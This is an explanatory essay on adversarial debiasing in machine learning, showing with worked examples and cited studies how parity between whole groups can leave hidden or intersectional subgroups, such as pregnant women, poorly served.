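# Subgroup unfairness under adversarial debiasing: how removing a protected attribute can harm hidden subgroups

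## What is adversarial debiasing, and what does it promise?

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine learning model so that its decisions carry no trace of a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not unfairly depend. During training, developers pair the model with a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's output. Training adjusts the model until it does its own job well and the adversary can do little better than guess. The groups then look alike on average, but a smaller part of one group, such as pregnant women, may still fare badly, because the average for all women barely reflects the results for a few of them.

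### Why deleting the column is not enough

If a model treats women worse, deleting the column that records sex tends not to fix it, because other columns carry much of the same information. Computer scientists call deleting the column fairness through unawareness. The guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a model that recommends redundancies based on working hours. If more women than men in the sector work part-time, the model may discriminate by sex even though nobody's sex is in the data. Features like working hours are called proxies, and the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists a person's location as another common one.

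Together, proxies can predict a protected attribute very accurately. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured this by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything else in a dataset. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, the AUC for sex was 0.93. This is unsurprising, since Adult has a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife". On a collection of chest X-rays, which have no column for sex to delete, it was 0.998. Race was harder to predict in two other datasets (AUC just under 0.7 in both), so the size of the problem depends on the data.

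A developer could also delete the strongest proxies. Ceccon and colleagues found that this can reduce the risk of discrimination, but working hours also bear on income, so deleting that column discards useful information. Training with an adversary is more selective. It keeps the columns but removes the information about sex from what the model computes from them. Edwards and Storkey (2015) brought this idea to fairness in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They took it from domain adaptation, where an adversary helps a model trained on one kind of data work on another, and from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

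### One round of training

Suppose a clinic trains a model to decide which patients get a follow-up appointment. In each round of training, this model, the predictor, scores a batch of patient records. The training program compares the scores with the patients' true condition, and the size of the error is the task loss. The adversary then receives only the scores and estimates the probability that each patient is a woman. The program compares these estimates with the patients' recorded sex to calculate the adversary's loss.

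The program then makes two updates. It adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss, which improves its next guesses, and it adjusts the predictor's weights to lower the task loss while raising the adversary's loss. To raise the adversary's loss, the program has to calculate how a small change in each score would have changed the adversary's error, so the adversary receives the predictor's continuous score rather than a yes or no. The program then moves on to the next batch. The patients' sex has to be on file during training because the adversary needs it to learn.

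Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fairness Road*, write the whole contest as a single objective, in which f is the predictor and g the adversary:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(f)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(f,g)$$

Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises this expression by making its own loss small, while the predictor minimises it by making the task loss small and the adversary's loss large. λ sets how heavily the predictor is penalised for revealing the protected attribute. In a population that is half female, an adversary with no information about sex predicts 50% every time and has a loss of about 0.69 on the usual logarithmic scale. Suppose a change to the predictor would raise the adversary's loss from 0.60 to 0.69, but would also raise the task loss from 0.40 to 0.45. With λ at 0.1, the objective rises from 0.340 to 0.381, so training rejects the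 change. With λ at 1, it falls from −0.20 to −0.24, so training accepts it. At λ = 0 the adversary has no influence. At very high values, the predictor can drift towards giving everyone the same score, which reveals nothing to any adversary but is useless to the clinic.

The best-known version of the method, from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), adds another term to the update. The step that most improves the task may also help the adversary, by more than the penalty offsets. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the task step that lies along the direction that improves the adversary.

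They also built a toy example to show what a solution can look like. A coin flip, r, assigns each person to one of two groups. The outcome depends on a hidden quantity that is higher on average in one group, and the model receives r and u, a noisy measurement of that quantity. Ordinary training gives both inputs a weight of 0.7. Adversarial training gives u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, which cancels the average difference in u between the groups. This makes the model's output independent of group membership, but the model needs r to do it. Deleting r would leave u, which still correlates with the group.

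### Two meanings of equal treatment

The value of the adversary's failure depends on which kind of equality the developer wants. Suppose a town has 500 women and 500 men, and 200 of the women and 100 of the men have a condition that needs a follow-up appointment. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the trait, is 40% for women and 20% for men.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The clinic satisfies it by offering 150 appointments to women and 150 to men, 30% of each group. But even the best possible choice of patients then leaves 50 ill women without an appointment and gives 50 appointments to healthy men. This is an instance of a general limit, which *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) restates from earlier work. Under demographic parity, the error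 rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Here, each group's error rate is 10%. The limit applies only to the sum, so all the errors may fall on one group.

Equalized odds allows for different base rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro defined it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires that the decision not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal true positive rates (the share of ill people who get an appointment) and equal false positive rates (the share of healthy people who get one). If the clinic's model offers appointments to 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups, 180 + 30 = 210 women and 90 + 40 = 130 men get one. This model satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, and the same would be true of a model that made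 no mistakes.

This is probably a decisive point in favour of equalized odds where the records are sound. But equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so if past doctors overlooked the illness more often in women, a model that copies their records exactly will count as fair. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) prefers demographic parity because it does not use the recorded outcomes, and so does not carry old differences in base rates into new decisions. The choice depends on whether the recorded difference between groups is real, which no training procedure can determine from the records alone.

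### What the adversary receives

Developers choose between the two conditions by choosing the adversary's inputs. To aim for demographic parity, they give the adversary only the predictor's decision or the score behind it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if even the best possible adversary predicts sex no better with the decision than without it, then the decision carries no information about sex, which is equivalent to demographic parity.

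To aim for equalized odds, the developer also gives the adversary the true outcome. In the town above, two thirds of the people with the condition are women, so the adversary can guess "woman" for an ill patient whatever the predictor does. The predictor can only reduce how much its own decision helps the adversary beyond this, and equalized odds holds when the decision adds nothing. A narrower variant trains the adversary only on people who share one true outcome. This equalizes one of the two error rates, a condition known as equality of opportunity. Beutel, Chen, Zhao and Chi used this variant in 2017 and found that the fairness a model reached could vary with the balance of the groups in the training data.

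The most demanding design gives the adversary the whole representation, the internal numerical description of a person that a model computes and bases its predictions on. Edwards and Storkey used this design, as did Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. Madras and colleagues had in mind a data owner that sells representations to companies without knowing what they will use them for. The owner wants every later use to be fair, even if a buyer sets out to discriminate.

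Their guarantee works because an adversary can copy any classifier built on the representation. Suppose a buyer's classifier approves 60% of women and 40% of men. An adversary that copies it and guesses "woman" for every approval and "man" for every refusal would be right about 60% of the women and 60% of the men. Madras and colleagues score an adversary by adding these two shares and subtracting one, so this one would score 0.2, the same as the gap between the approval rates. The best adversary scores at least as well, so if it scores zero, no classifier built on the representation can have a gap. The guarantee is for demographic parity if the adversary doesn't see the true outcome, and for equalized odds if it does. But it depends on the best adversary scoring zero, and the network that a developer trains may be weaker than the best one.

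Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. In Dutch, a standard benchmark, Parikh and colleagues removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, then trained a representation to hide the protected attribute. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. When they hid the attribute only among people with the same outcome, the equalized odds gap was 0.03 and the demographic parity gap was still 0.27. These runs used a normalizing flow, which needs no adversary, but the conflict arises with any method of removing the information. None of the methods they tried removed all of it. On every dataset, newly trained classifiers could still predict the attribute from the representation slightly better than chance.

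### The early results, and where the method stands now

The early experiments, from 2017 and 2018, used small models. Zhang and colleagues debiased a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, with equalized odds as the target. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The share of high-income people the model missed stayed at 45% for women and rose from 37% to 43% for men. Both gaps nearly closed, as promised, but the second narrowed because the model got worse for men. An earlier model by Beutel and colleagues had false positive rates of 3% for women and 18% for men after debiasing, but it targeted equality of opportunity, which constrains only one kind of error.

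Zhang and colleagues called the training "often touchy", and it still is. Their proof that training ends in a fair model needs mathematical conditions that, as they acknowledge, neural networks mostly do not meet. The predictor learns very little from an adversary that is too good, as Edwards and Storkey observed, and is misled by one that is too poor. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, includes the 2018 method, and its user guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, describes these difficulties openly. In the guide's first example on Adult, the model puts 98% of women and 48% of men in the same income class, a gap of 50 points that careful tuning reduces to 13. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that adversarial debiasing, used as a baseline on the same data, left an average demographic parity gap of 16 points and varied widely from run to run. The paper's own method left a gap of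 about 2 points.

Researchers still use adversaries, mostly on representations. *FairITR* (2026) applies one to rules that choose between medical treatments, *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) to the prices a seller offers different customers, and *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) to the order in which flood victims in Bangladesh receive aid. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies an adversary that predicts gender from a model's image features. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train the adversary separately, after the representation is finished, and use it to test the representation on fresh data. If the test cannot show with high confidence that the gap stays under a limit set by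 the user, the procedure returns no model.

### Groups and the subgroups inside them

Most of these designs have the adversary predict one attribute and compare whole groups. A subgroup is any part of such a group, such as women over sixty or women who work nights. An intersectional subgroup, such as black women, is defined by a combination of protected attributes. A hidden subgroup is one that developers do not specify to the training procedure, whether or not the data would reveal it. An intersectional subgroup can also be hidden. For example, black women are hidden from a procedure that receives only sex, but not from one that also receives race and uses the combination.

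Suppose 4% of the women in the town of 1,000, or 20 people, are pregnant. The clinic's adversary is trained on a column for sex, and no column records pregnancy. Some of the 20 might be easy to identify from a prescription or a scan, but nothing in the training objective refers to them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) pointed out, years before anyone trained an adversary for fairness, that statistical parity for a group does not imply statistical parity for its subsets. Pregnant women are also the example used in the original warning about adversarial debiasing and hidden subgroups.

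## Where does the warning about hidden subgroups come from?

Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues gave the warning in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021). Most of the paper is about whether image generators produce members of every group equally often, and the warning takes up one paragraph of the discussion. It is that if an adversary removes all information about sex from a model, in a population where some of the women are pregnant, the generator may settle on the main subgroup, women who are not pregnant. The unfairness would then move from "a male-female problem to a pregnant and non-pregnant problem".

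Kenfack and colleagues present harm to hidden subgroups from adversarial debiasing as a risk, but they did not train a model to test whether it happens. Their experiments studied generators without a fairness adversary. How strongly those experiments support the warning depends on how generators lose subgroups and whether debiasing can cause the same loss.

### How a generator loses a subgroup

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial examples such as images or patient records, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an example is real. The two networks share one objective, in which x is a real example, z is the random input, G is the generator and D is the discriminator's estimate:

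$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator raises this value by giving real examples high probabilities and artificial ones low probabilities. The generator lowers it by producing examples that receive high probabilities. If training succeeded completely, the artificial examples would have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator could do no better than output 0.5 for every example.

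Training often falls short of this. In mode collapse, the generator fails to produce some kinds of examples found in its training data. A generator of handwritten digits might produce convincing 1s and 7s but hardly any 4s.

Small subgroups are easy to lose in this way. Suppose a GAN trains on the records of the town of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are pregnant women, and its generator reproduces everyone else perfectly but never produces a pregnant woman. The discriminator can then be sure a record is real only if it shows a pregnancy, as 2% of the real records do. In an equal mix of real and artificial records, the best discriminator would be right 51% of the time instead of 50%, so the omission barely increases the generator's loss. Training also does little to correct the omission, because the generator's weights change only in response to the discriminator's scores for records the generator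 has produced, and none of those records is of a pregnant woman.

### Three experiments without a fairness adversary

Kenfack and colleagues made their first two groups, one light and one dark, by inverting the colours of some images in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They then trained a stacked GAN, which builds an image in stages, on equal numbers of each. They repeated the training ten times, drew 1,000 images from each generator (100 per digit) and sorted them by average brightness. Some generators produced mostly light images and others mostly dark ones. Kenfack and colleagues list six of the ten as uneven.

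The favoured group changed from run to run, so neither group was consistently disadvantaged in this experiment, and which one lost out seems to have been a matter of chance. But a hospital that trains one generator and uses its output for years could disadvantage the same group the whole time.

They also trained generators with 70% of the images in one group and 30% in the other, and then the reverse. Most of the generated images came from the larger group. This is weaker evidence, because a generator that copied its training data faithfully would do the same.

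The second dataset was SVHN, about 73,000 photographs of house numbers. Kenfack and colleagues darkened half of them and trained five generators on the result. Most of the generators again produced images disproportionately from one group, although the training data was balanced.

The third experiment used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, 61.4% of them women. A GAN designed for high-resolution images produced mostly women, as the data would suggest. It also produced few dark-skinned faces over several runs, and most of the Black faces it did produce were of worse quality. This looks more like the loss of a subgroup, but the paper does not give the share of dark-skinned people in CelebA, so it is unclear whether the generator lost them or reproduced a shortage in the data.

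The balanced runs are therefore the best evidence in the paper, because they show that a GAN can neglect a group that makes up half of its training data. A group of 2% would probably fare worse, although none of the three experiments measured the loss of a subgroup inside a larger group.

### Does the result carry over to debiasing?

The experiments give a reason to worry about pregnant women in artificial data, but they aren't evidence that a fairness adversary causes the problem. To test that, a researcher would have to train the same generator with and without the adversary and count the pregnant women in each output. A suitable design, FairGAN by Xu and colleagues, existed by 2018. Its generator trains against the usual discriminator and a second one that predicts the protected attribute. Kenfack and colleagues discuss FairGAN and planned a comparison with it, but their 2021 experiments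 do not include one.

Much adversarial debiasing also involves no generator. Instead, an encoder, the part of a model that computes representations, produces one for each real patient's record. The records of 20 pregnant women therefore produce 20 representations, and mode collapse cannot remove anyone. But the encoder can give a pregnant woman nearly the same representation as a woman of the same age and medical history who is not pregnant. A clinic's model that works from these representations would then have to treat the two alike, even if only one of them needed an urgent appointment.

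These failures need different tests. Researchers can test a generator by counting the pregnant women among its artificial records. To test an encoder, they can train a new classifier to predict pregnancy from the representations and check whether the classifier beats chance. A generator that rarely produces records of pregnant women harms them when somebody trains another model on its output, whereas a faulty encoder affects the clinic's own patients directly. Extra records of pregnant women may well repair a generator, but they would probably do little for an encoder whose training penalises it for distinguishing pregnant women from other patients.

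The 2021 paragraph discusses learning fair representations, but the failure it describes is mode collapse, in which a generator converges on part of the data. The warning may still be right about encoders, but mode collapse cannot be the reason. A better reason is that a representation that reveals pregnancy also reveals sex, so an adversary trained to predict sex penalises it.

### Two remedies and a caveat

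Kenfack and colleagues proposed two remedies for generators. One is to condition the GAN on the group label by giving the label to both networks as an extra input. A user can then generate 500 women and 500 men. But the generator could still make all 500 women non-pregnant, and the paper acknowledges that with conditioning "biases may shift to subgroups". Adding pregnancy as a second label would help, but only if the data records it.

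The other remedy is an ensemble, a set of generators trained one after another. Each new generator is penalised more the closer its examples are to those of the earlier generators, which pushes it towards parts of the data they have missed. When a user draws examples, the procedure favours the generators least likely to have produced what the user already has. This needs no labels, so in principle it could reach a hidden subgroup. But a generator can also lower its penalty by changing the background or the lighting, without recovering any of the missing people. Kenfack and colleagues left testing the ensemble to future work.

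The same researchers continued to use adversaries. A few months later, Kenfack and three co-authors published *Adversarial Stacked Auto-Encoders for Fair Representation Learning* (2021), which trains encoders against a sequence of adversaries to get closer to the best possible adversary. It aims for a tighter guarantee of fairness between groups.

Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues (2022) returned to generators in *RepFair-GAN*. They again darkened half of the house numbers, and found that on average 60% of the generated images were dark. A purely random skew should have averaged out over repeated runs, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. They attribute the skew to the gradient norm, the size of the adjustment that a group's examples produce in the discriminator. It was larger for the dark images, and the difference grew during training. To reduce the skew, they train the discriminator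 on one group at a time and cap the size of each adjustment. On the handwritten digits, this reduced the gap between the groups from about 18 percentage points to 3. The cap needs tuning, since training failed when it was very low and the skew came back when it was high.

The digit experiment is also relevant to the caveat about conditioning, because controlling the labelled attribute did not balance the unlabelled one. This GAN received the digit as a label, so a user could ask for any number of 4s. But within each digit, it generated too many images with a black background, even though the training data was balanced. The paper's own remedy has the same limit, because it requires a label for each group it balances.

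### Newer generators and small groups

Later work is more mixed on whether generators lose groups by default. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a much stronger GAN, on sets of 12,000 faces in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. Crowd workers labelled the generated faces by perceived race, and in every case the shares matched the training data to within the margin of error. This is evidence against the claim that GANs inevitably favour one group, and it suggests that the 2021 skews were partly due to the particular models and training.

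The same study found a loss at a later stage, called truncation. Many users of image generators apply it to get better-looking pictures with less variety, by pulling the random input towards its average. In FFHQ, a standard collection of faces, about 4% of the people were Black. The generator reproduced this share, but strong truncation reduced it to zero. Truncation also reduced the share of white faces when they were the minority, so it isn't biased against Black faces in particular. It removes whatever is far from the average. Pregnant women are also 4% of the town's women.

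Hospital records are closer to the pregnancy case than faces are. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three GANs on intensive care records from Boston, again with no fairness adversary. They divided the patients by age, race, sex and whether they died, and called a subgroup highly underrepresented if its share of the artificial records was below 80% of its share of the real ones. The three GANs left 25, 24 and 21 subgroups highly underrepresented. Some of this is probably noise, because many subgroups are small and a similar number were heavily overrepresented. But when the researchers added artificial records for the smallest subgroups before training, the numbers fell to 12, 13 and 16. Anyone testing an adversary would therefore have to compare its subgroup losses with those that occur without one.

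### What happens when developers correct the shares

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, tested the first of the 2021 remedies on current models. They proved that a generator can produce groups in exactly the right proportions and still model one much worse than another. They measured this with recall, the share of a group's real variety that the generator can produce. Low recall means that some kinds of people in the group are missing, but it does not show which.

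In one version of a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, conditioning on gender widened the gap in recall between men and women from 4.2 to 6.8 points. In another version, it narrowed the gap from 4.4 to 2.7 points. Conditioning also narrowed the gap in three of four language models that wrote biographies, but widened it in the fourth. The 2021 caveat therefore holds for some models but not in general. Training on whichever group the model currently handled worse was more reliable. It cut the 4.2-point gap to 0.2 points, but recall for the better-served group fell from 91.7% to 86.6%.

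In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) tested how correcting one attribute affects others. They applied a published debiasing method to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, correcting eight attributes, including gender, age and ethnicity, one at a time in pictures of 26 occupations. Other attributes became less balanced in over 29% of cases. In a separate analysis, they estimated the effect of balancing ethnicity among athletes by requesting each ethnicity in turn and pooling the images. The gender balance got worse because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. As in the pregnancy example, correcting one attribute leaves a combination, here South Asian women, nearly absent.

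d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, report a similar shift. They used guidance, which nudges each image towards a chosen attribute while the diffusion model is producing it, to balance faces with and without glasses. By their discrepancy scores, the share of faces with glasses rose from about 7% to 39% at the strongest setting, while the more common sex went from about 57% of the images to 74%. Men probably wear glasses more often than women in these photographs, in which case the cause is a correlation between the attributes and not mode collapse. Another of their examples looks more like collapse. When they steered a face generator towards equal numbers of men and women, every face in the sample turned to the front and centre. They add a second term that pushes images back towards rarer kinds, and they recommend that developers consider combinations of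 attributes.

Guidance can also create imbalance even when nobody is trying to correct one. In a test with coloured digits, where colour stood for gender, *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) traces most of the growth in imbalance to guidance, and finds that the same model can favour either colour depending on the classifier that guides it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, raised and lowered the bias of finished diffusion models by changing only the sampling settings. Guidance and sampling settings, like truncation, can therefore make a subgroup disappear after training, so checking the trained model at one setting does not cover the others.

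The debiasing methods in these newer studies steer a generator towards chosen proportions, whereas an adversary hides the attribute. The studies make the 2021 warning more plausible for generators, since they show that correcting one attribute does disturb others, but they don't measure the effect of an adversary.

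## How can a model treat two groups equally and still mistreat part of one?

Demographic parity and equalized odds constrain only averages over whole groups, so a model that makes decisions about real patients can satisfy either one and still fail pregnant women, even without mode collapse.

### What parity fixes

The share of women who get an appointment is the average of the shares in each subgroup of women, weighted by the size of the subgroup. If the subgroups g cover all women without overlapping, then:

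$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{woman})=\sum_{g}P(g\mid\text{woman})\;P(\text{accept}\mid g,\text{woman})$$

Demographic parity requires the left side to equal the rate for men. It places no condition on the separate rates on the right.

Suppose a city has 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and 2,000 (4%) of the women are pregnant. The clinic's model accepts 50% of men, 52% of women who are not pregnant and 2% of pregnant women. It therefore accepts 25,000 men and 25,000 women, but only 40 of those women are pregnant. Parity between men and women is exact, so an adversary given only the decision can't predict a patient's sex better than chance. Its loss stays at 0.69, the value for pure guessing, and it provides no further signal for changing the model.

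This is possible because the subgroup is small. There are 24 other women for every pregnant one, so a gain of one percentage point for the others balances a loss of 24 points for pregnant women. The model could preserve parity by accepting every pregnant woman and 47.9% of other women, or by accepting no pregnant women and 52.1% of the others. Parity therefore gives a subgroup of 4% no protection. It does protect larger subgroups to some extent. If 40% of the women were pregnant, a model that refused them all would have to accept 83% of the others. If a subgroup made up 80% of women, its acceptance rate could not fall below 37.5%, even if the model accepted every woman outside it.

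### Black men and white women

The clinic's adversary misses pregnancy because no column records it. But a model can also mistreat a subgroup when the data records every attribute that defines it and training checks each one separately. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the population is split evenly among the four combinations of race (black or white) and sex, and the model accepts only black men and white women.

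| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model shows perfect parity for sex and for race separately, but violates it as badly as possible for every combination of the two. If a developer trained this model against one adversary that predicts sex and another that predicts race, neither could beat chance. A single adversary that predicts the combination could, because knowing the decision narrows four possible combinations to two and cuts the adversary's loss from 1.39 to 0.69.

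Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains that the name refers to drawing electoral districts to fix a result in advance. The name suggests that the unfairness is deliberate, and it can be. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest of them, so well-qualified minority candidates lose out.

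However, Kearns and colleagues stress that gerrymandering can also be inadvertent. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), tests whether the problem is "only a theoretical curiosity". On four datasets, including Adult and a set of law students' records, they trained linear classifiers to have equal false positive rates across the groups defined by each protected attribute separately. They then searched for subgroups with unusual false positive rates and often found substantial fairness violations, although nobody had designed the models to be unfair. But the training method was not adversarial, and the researchers measured everything on the training data, so the study is only indirect evidence about adversarial debiasing.

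### Independence overall and within subgroups

Both examples are cases of a general fact about probability. Write Ŷ for the decision, A for the protected attribute and G for a variable that divides people into subgroups, such as age band. Demographic parity is marginal independence, which means that Ŷ is independent of A over the whole population. Equal treatment inside every subgroup is conditional independence, which means that Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same value of G. Marginal independence does not imply conditional independence:

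$$\hat{Y}\perp A\quad\not\Rightarrow\quad \hat{Y}\perp A\mid G$$

Suppose half the men and half the women are under 50. The model accepts 70% of the younger women and 30% of the younger men, but 30% of the older women and 70% of the older men. The overall acceptance rate is 50% for each sex because the 40-point gap favoring younger women offsets the 40-point gap favoring older men.

A model can also treat men and women equally at every age but unequally overall. If it accepts 20% of younger people and 80% of older people regardless of sex, it will accept a larger share of women than men when the women are older on average. If every combination of sex and age has the same acceptance rate, however, men and women will have the same overall rate too (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, 2025). In practice, a model can score well on subgroup fairness and still treat whole groups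 unequally, because the measures often give small subgroups little weight. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) has an example with sparse subgroups in which a gap of 0.4 remains on a single attribute.

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, prove that checking one attribute at a time is enough if the protected attributes are independent of each other both in the population and among people who received the same decision. The ratios between groups' acceptance rates then multiply. If the model accepts men 1.1 times as often as women and white people 1.2 times as often as black people, the best-treated combination of gender and race is accepted at most 1.32 times as often as the worst-treated one. If both ratios are 1, no combination can be worse off than another.

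The example of black men and white women meets only half of this requirement. Race and sex are independent in the population but not among accepted people, where everyone who is black is a man. Pregnancy more clearly fails the requirement because it is never independent of sex. Molina and Loiseau consider the conditions too strong to expect in real data. They also note that in earlier experiments, unfairness on single attributes and unfairness on combinations of attributes were sometimes equal, sometimes correlated and sometimes unrelated.

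### Why training may drift towards such a model

Training won't necessarily find an unfair solution just because one exists, but there are some reasons to think it might. The simplest is that both losses are averages over patients, and pregnant women are only 2% of the patients. If a change to the predictor lowers everyone else's average task loss by 0.01, it lowers the overall average even if it raises the average loss of pregnant women by 0.48. About half of all batches of 32 records would include no pregnant women.

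The adversary's influence is weighted in the same way. Suppose the model starts by accepting 50% of men and 42% of women who are not pregnant. Raising the rate for women who are not pregnant by one percentage point raises the overall rate for women by 0.96 points, while the same increase for pregnant women raises it by 0.04. Training will therefore close the gap mostly by accepting more women who are not pregnant. Once the average rates for men and women match, an adversary that sees only decisions no longer pushes the model to change.

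*Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses a thought experiment to describe a similar drift in online advertising. A company advertises a job to qualified men and women, but a seller of household goods outbids it for the attention of new mothers. When the company notices that it is reaching too few women, it raises its bids for women in general. The advert then reaches more women who aren't new mothers, because there is less competition for their attention. Eventually it reaches men and women equally, but new mothers still don't see it. The company may have no way to find out, because employers often lack data on parental status and may not be allowed to collect it.

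In this story, the mothers were missing from the start, and the correction merely failed to help them. The clinic's model could also arrive at the same final rates in different ways:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women, not pregnant | Pregnant women | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing, case A | 50% | 42% | 2% | 40.4% |
| Before debiasing, case B | 50% | 42% | 40% | 41.9% |
| After debiasing, both cases | 50% | 52% | 2% | 50% |

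In case A, debiasing leaves an existing harm in place but makes it harder to see because the group's average now looks fair, while in case B debiasing creates a new harm. Both are mathematically possible, and we can't tell from the final rates which one happened.

Case B needs an additional cause, because nothing in the objective rewards refusing pregnant women as such. One possible cause is a feature that most of the majority share. To raise the average for women, training could put more weight on a prescription for the contraceptive pill, which few men and few pregnant women have. Pregnant women would gain nothing from this, and would lose if training then lowered all scores to keep the number of appointments steady. The task loss works against such a change by penalising the model for refusing women who need an appointment, but only in proportion to their 2% share, and a high λ weakens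 it further relative to the adversary. If the records show clearly who is pregnant and the model is flexible enough to use them, training may well find a solution that treats everyone properly. The argument proves that harm is possible under parity and gives some reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't show that new harm is likely.

The available evidence suggests that adversarial debiasing neglects some subgroups more than it harms them in new ways. Grari and colleagues trained the method of Zhang and colleagues for demographic parity on two datasets, Adult and Compas (records on criminal defendants). Within each age band, they measured the gap between the sexes on Adult and between racial groups on Compas. The gaps were generally smaller than in a model trained without an adversary. But they varied a lot, and some stayed high, especially in age bands that had few people or where one group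 far outnumbered the other. Grari and colleagues attribute this to the constraint applying only to global averages, so that training concentrates on the ages with the most people.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) offers evidence that reducing inequality between groups can increase inequality within them. It uses an index of income inequality from economics to split the inequality in a model's outcomes into a between-group part and a within-group part. The paper compares two models held to the same accuracy, one with the least total inequality and one that minimises only the between-group part. It proves that if the second has less between-group inequality than the first, it must have more within-group inequality, by enough to make its total higher. This comparison is with the best available model, though, and the model a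 developer started from may have been worse than either.

Their experiment does compare with the starting point. On Compas, they gradually tightened a constraint on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the gap between the groups closed, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range. However, the index measures differences between individuals, most of which have nothing to do with any recognisable subgroup. If an appointment counts as a benefit of 1 and a refusal as 0, the clinic's 50/52/2 model has a total inequality of 0.5, and the difference between pregnant and other women accounts for only about 0.01 of it. Inequality within a group can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to a characteristic like pregnancy.

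### Would a better-informed adversary detect the harm?

A defender of the method could reply that the adversary in the 50/52/2 example receives unusually little information, because in practice adversaries usually receive the predictor's continuous score. Suppose the model gave every man a score of 0.50, every pregnant woman 0.02 and every other woman 0.52. A flexible adversary could then infer everyone's sex from the score and would penalise the model heavily.

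This helps only if the adversary is flexible enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that fooling an adversary restricted to simple functions rules out only the relationships those functions can express. An adversary that fits a straight line to the score would detect no relationship here, since the average score is 0.50 for both sexes.

A score adversary rules out crude versions of the problem, but even a perfect one can miss the harm if the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose that in the city of 100,000, each tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and everyone who scores above 0.5 gets an appointment. Of the 2,000 pregnant women, 1,960 score below 0.5 and 40 score above it. The score carries no information about sex, yet the model accepts only 2% of pregnant women.

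The next option is to give the adversary more facts about each person. This works in the example of black men and white women. If the adversary for sex also receives race, it can guess sex correctly every time, because every black patient with an appointment is a man and every white patient with one is a woman.

Giving pregnancy status to an adversary that predicts sex works badly. Pregnancy already identifies a patient as a woman, so the model's decisions about pregnant patients add no information about sex. The adversary can learn only from decisions about everyone else, where the model accepts 50% of men and 52% of women. Using this difference lowers the adversary's loss by about 0.0002 and pushes the model to accept slightly fewer of the women who are not pregnant. Training would correct this 2-point gap but leave the 48-point gap affecting pregnant women.

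To detect the harm, the adversary would have to predict pregnancy instead of sex. Pregnant women are 2% of all patients, but 3.9% of those refused and 0.08% of those accepted. Access to the decision would therefore reduce this adversary's loss from 0.098 to 0.086, which is enough to affect training, but the clinic would need a pregnancy column in its data to train the adversary. Giving an adversary that predicts sex the whole representation doesn't solve the problem either, and training against it can remove information about pregnancy that the clinic needs.

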